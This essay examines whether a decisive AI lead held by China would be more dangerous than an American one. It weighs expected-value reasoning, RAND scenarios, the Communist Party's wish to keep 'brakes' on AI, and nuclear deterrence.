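A simple calculation shows what is right about this reply and what it assumes. Let *B* be how much a country's leaders would value ruling others, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, *C* the loss from trying at all, and *L* the further loss if the attempt fails. Their expected gain from an attempt is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *C*.

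Suppose that an attempt today would have a 10% chance of success and cost 100, and that failure would mean a nuclear war, with a loss of 1,000. With a decisive strategic advantage, the chance of success rises to 99.9% and the cost falls to 1. All these numbers are invented:

| How much leaders value ruling others | Expected gain today | Expected gain with a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | −1,000 | −2 |
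| A little (10) | −999 | +8 |
| A great deal (500) | −950 | +498 |

Today, leaders would not try to rule other countries whether they had a strong wish to do so, a weak one or none, so we can't tell from China's restraint which of these describes its leaders. With a decisive AI advantage, even leaders with a weak wish to rule others would gain by acting on it, and only those with no such wish would hold back. The advantage would remove the reason for suppressing an existing wish without creating a new one.

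A reader who answers "obviously" is therefore assuming that no government belongs in the top row. That assumption may be wrong if only conquest is at stake, because leaders might see foreign populations as a burden. But leaders would also value safety. If their country had the only superintelligence, they would know that other countries were trying to build one, and that their advantage might end when those countries succeeded. Even leaders with no interest in governing Brazil would have a strong reason to stop it from building a superintelligence.

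The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial test of what a country does with a decisive lead. The United States neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses this example to ask people who want to win an AI race what they would do afterwards. The American bomb immediately made other countries want their own, and Gwern suspects that the winners of an AI race would also put off the hard decisions. But the test is weak, because the United States had few bombs in those years and a war against the Soviet army would have brought terrible losses. A superintelligence might make the decision to conquer a rival much easier.

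### What would make China different?

The calculation works for any country, so it cannot explain why a Chinese monopoly would be worse than an American one. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, complains that people in the AI race assume without argument that it would be.

One possible answer is that China has territorial aims it has not yet achieved. It claims Taiwan, most of the South China Sea and land that India governs. Its leaders already value these a great deal, and American power is a large part of what makes them hard to take. Taiwan would be in danger under a decisive Chinese lead even if Beijing had no wider ambitions. The United States has no comparable claim to a self-governing democracy of 23 million people.

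Another answer is that a Chinese leader faces much weaker checks than an American president, who must contend with courts, elections, a free press and soldiers who may refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because such checks make it possible to correct mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he doesn't want anyone to be able to lock theirs in. However, obedient AI could also help an American president escape those checks, so this difference might shrink when it mattered most.

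By Panickssery's reasoning, a dominant China may have less ideological reason than dominant democracies to change how other countries govern themselves. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that democracies use a lead in AI to offer authoritarian countries a choice: become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior AI-enhanced military. No prominent Chinese leader has proposed giving democracies such as Sweden a similar choice about becoming one-party states.

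These answers differ because they concern different victims. Taiwan and Chinese dissidents would probably have more to fear from a Chinese monopoly than from an American one, while the governments of Iran and Cuba would probably have less.

### Scenarios in which an authoritarian state leads

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research institute, try to imagine these outcomes in more detail. They interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they chose for their impact and do not present as predictions.

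In Pavel and colleagues' "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, AGI suits centralised governments better than democracies. China uses it throughout its economy and offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The United States suffers from disinformation, unemployment and unrest, then damages its own economy and alliances by trying to do without Chinese manufacturing. China gains influence without conquest. They list this as a case of one country leading AGI development, but most of China's influence comes from having the widest adoption of AGI and from American weakness.

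They also suggest that AGI could solve an old problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear. A loyal and truthful AGI would give a leader better advice, which might make him more careful because he would learn when a war was likely to go badly. But if he had a decisive strategic advantage, it might truthfully tell him that the war would go well.

In two other scenarios, China is not ahead. In "Cold War 2", China and the United States develop roughly equal AGI, arm themselves with it and try to lock other countries into their systems. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", the United States has a growing lead. China fears that it is falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, much as Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 under American economic pressure. Pavel and colleagues note that any powerful country might act this way if it expected to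 be permanently weak. If China were ahead, the United States could be the one to take drastic action.

### Would people be worse off?

Conquest is one worry, but an unassailable China might also shape how people live for centuries. It therefore matters what kind of future the party would create, however it gained that power.

There is a case for moderate hope. The party represses people largely because it fears losing power, and a government that nobody could overthrow might allow more criticism. AI could also help the party avoid economic disasters like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. Most people might be healthy, rich and fairly content.

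But secure governments don't always relax their control, and freedom to complain is worth less when complaints can't change anything. A party with a permanent monopoly on power could also end moral progress, even if nobody were miserable. Societies have extended concern to slaves, women and animals partly because people with unpopular views were free to argue with the authorities. The obstacle seems to be the political system rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has vigorous public debate.

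The comparison favors the West less than it seems to. Western societies have also produced some very cruel moral ideas, including that unbelievers deserve eternal torment. Their liberal institutions might not survive superintelligence either, especially if a few companies or officials controlled it.

China's aims would not matter if the AI escaped everyone's control, and the evidence on that risk is also mixed. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. But a government that controls its AI companies could order them all to stop, which would be much harder for Washington.

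### A party that wants brakes

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, thinks the party would be willing to give such an order. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the party fears someone, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power. He cites a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who oversees science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China should invest in AI but not go all out before it knew where the brakes were.

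Shih expects the party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI, with the job of stopping it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has someone who can shut down its AI, but he infers this from the practice at China's big internet companies and has not seen it himself. He says these people would act if, for example, an AI produced material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it.

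The party's fear of losing control at home might prevent China from ever gaining a decisive AI advantage, because human checks take time and a suspicious leader may not want any general or company to control a superintelligence.

Outside China, it could have the opposite effect, because restrictions on Chinese developers cannot stop a model built elsewhere. Suppose a Brazilian university published a model that could design computer viruses and also write brilliant Chinese-language satire about the party. China would want to suppress it for both reasons, while most other governments would object only to the viruses. If Chinese inspectors had the power to delete the model because it could design viruses, they could also use that power against a model that only wrote satire.

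Non-interference would do little to prevent this. Beijing could say that a dangerous AI threatens everyone and so is not Brazil's domestic affair. Zhao Tingyang's case for a world authority would make that argument easier. Beijing could also quote Xi's demand that AI stay under human control, or ask for Brazil's consent, which Brazil could hardly refuse.

The United States might also police AI abroad if it had the lead. Aschenbrenner wants it to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world" and back them with military power. Beijing would probably define dangerous AI more broadly than Washington, because "control" in Chinese policy can include political control.

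If China wanted authority only over AI, it could leave other governments in place, along with their elections and taxes. That would be an unusual kind of empire. But if AI ran the economy, the army and most people's access to information, little would be left for anyone else to decide.

### If rivals could still catch up

Suppose that in 2030 China had the most capable systems, with the United States six months behind. China would still have good reasons to behave well, since it would need customers and would not want to unite its rivals. But it would also have reasons to hurry. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two months ahead has no time for safety, while one with a two-year lead could spend six months on it. If the party's checks on a new system took four months, they would use up two thirds of China's lead.

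Beijing would also have to worry about what a frightened America might do. CNAS advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that the first country to have it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would have bypassed the US government's normal procedures.

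A Chinese leader who knew this might attack American data centres before Americans attacked his, even if he had no wish to rule anyone. He might instead offer inspections and mutual limits, which would do him less harm than a war. His choice would depend partly on Washington. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself resilient to a rival's AI-enabled forces instead of trying to win the race. If Americans believed they could survive being second, they would have less reason to strike, and China would have less reason to strike first.

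### If nobody could

Nuclear weapons make an unassailable lead hard to achieve. Suppose the United States had eight missile submarines at sea and Chinese AI gave China a 95% chance of destroying each one before it could fire. If the attempts were independent, the chance of destroying all eight would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one submarine would survive, with enough warheads to destroy China's largest cities. To be 99% sure of destroying all eight, China would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each.

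The attempts might not be independent. One method of tracking submarines could expose the whole fleet at once, or a single flaw could let it all escape. China would find it hard to know which without trying. So even if its lead were unassailable, Beijing might not be sure of that, and the fear of one surviving submarine could preserve some of today's caution.

If China did become sure of its position, its choices would look quite different from those it faced with a narrow lead. This comparison is conjecture:

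| | Narrow lead | Unassailable lead |
|---|---|---|
| What rivals could do | Catch up, steal the technology, sabotage it or go to war | Protest, or refuse to cooperate |
| Why China might keep its promises | It needs customers and fears an attack | Its leaders believe in them, or see no gain in breaking them |
| Taiwan | Still risky to attack | Probably China's first demand |
| AI in other countries | China offers limits on both sides, or tries to slow its rivals | China inspects it and shuts down what it dislikes |
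| Other governments | China competes for their support | They keep whatever powers China leaves them |

The demands over Taiwan and AI are the safest guesses, because China could make them without adopting new aims. It already wants Taiwan, and any country in this position would want to prevent a rival superintelligence. It is much less certain that China would go on to change other countries' governments or take their land, and neither Panickssery's evidence nor his reader's reply can settle that question.

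China's aims could also change with time. Xi is 73, and an unassailable lead might long outlast him. His generation grew up in a poor country that feared both superpowers, and its promises not to seek hegemony come from that experience. A Chinese leader born in 2040 might never have known a foreign government that could refuse China anything. Americans in 1895 also had no plans for military bases all over the world, but their grandchildren came to think of them as normal.
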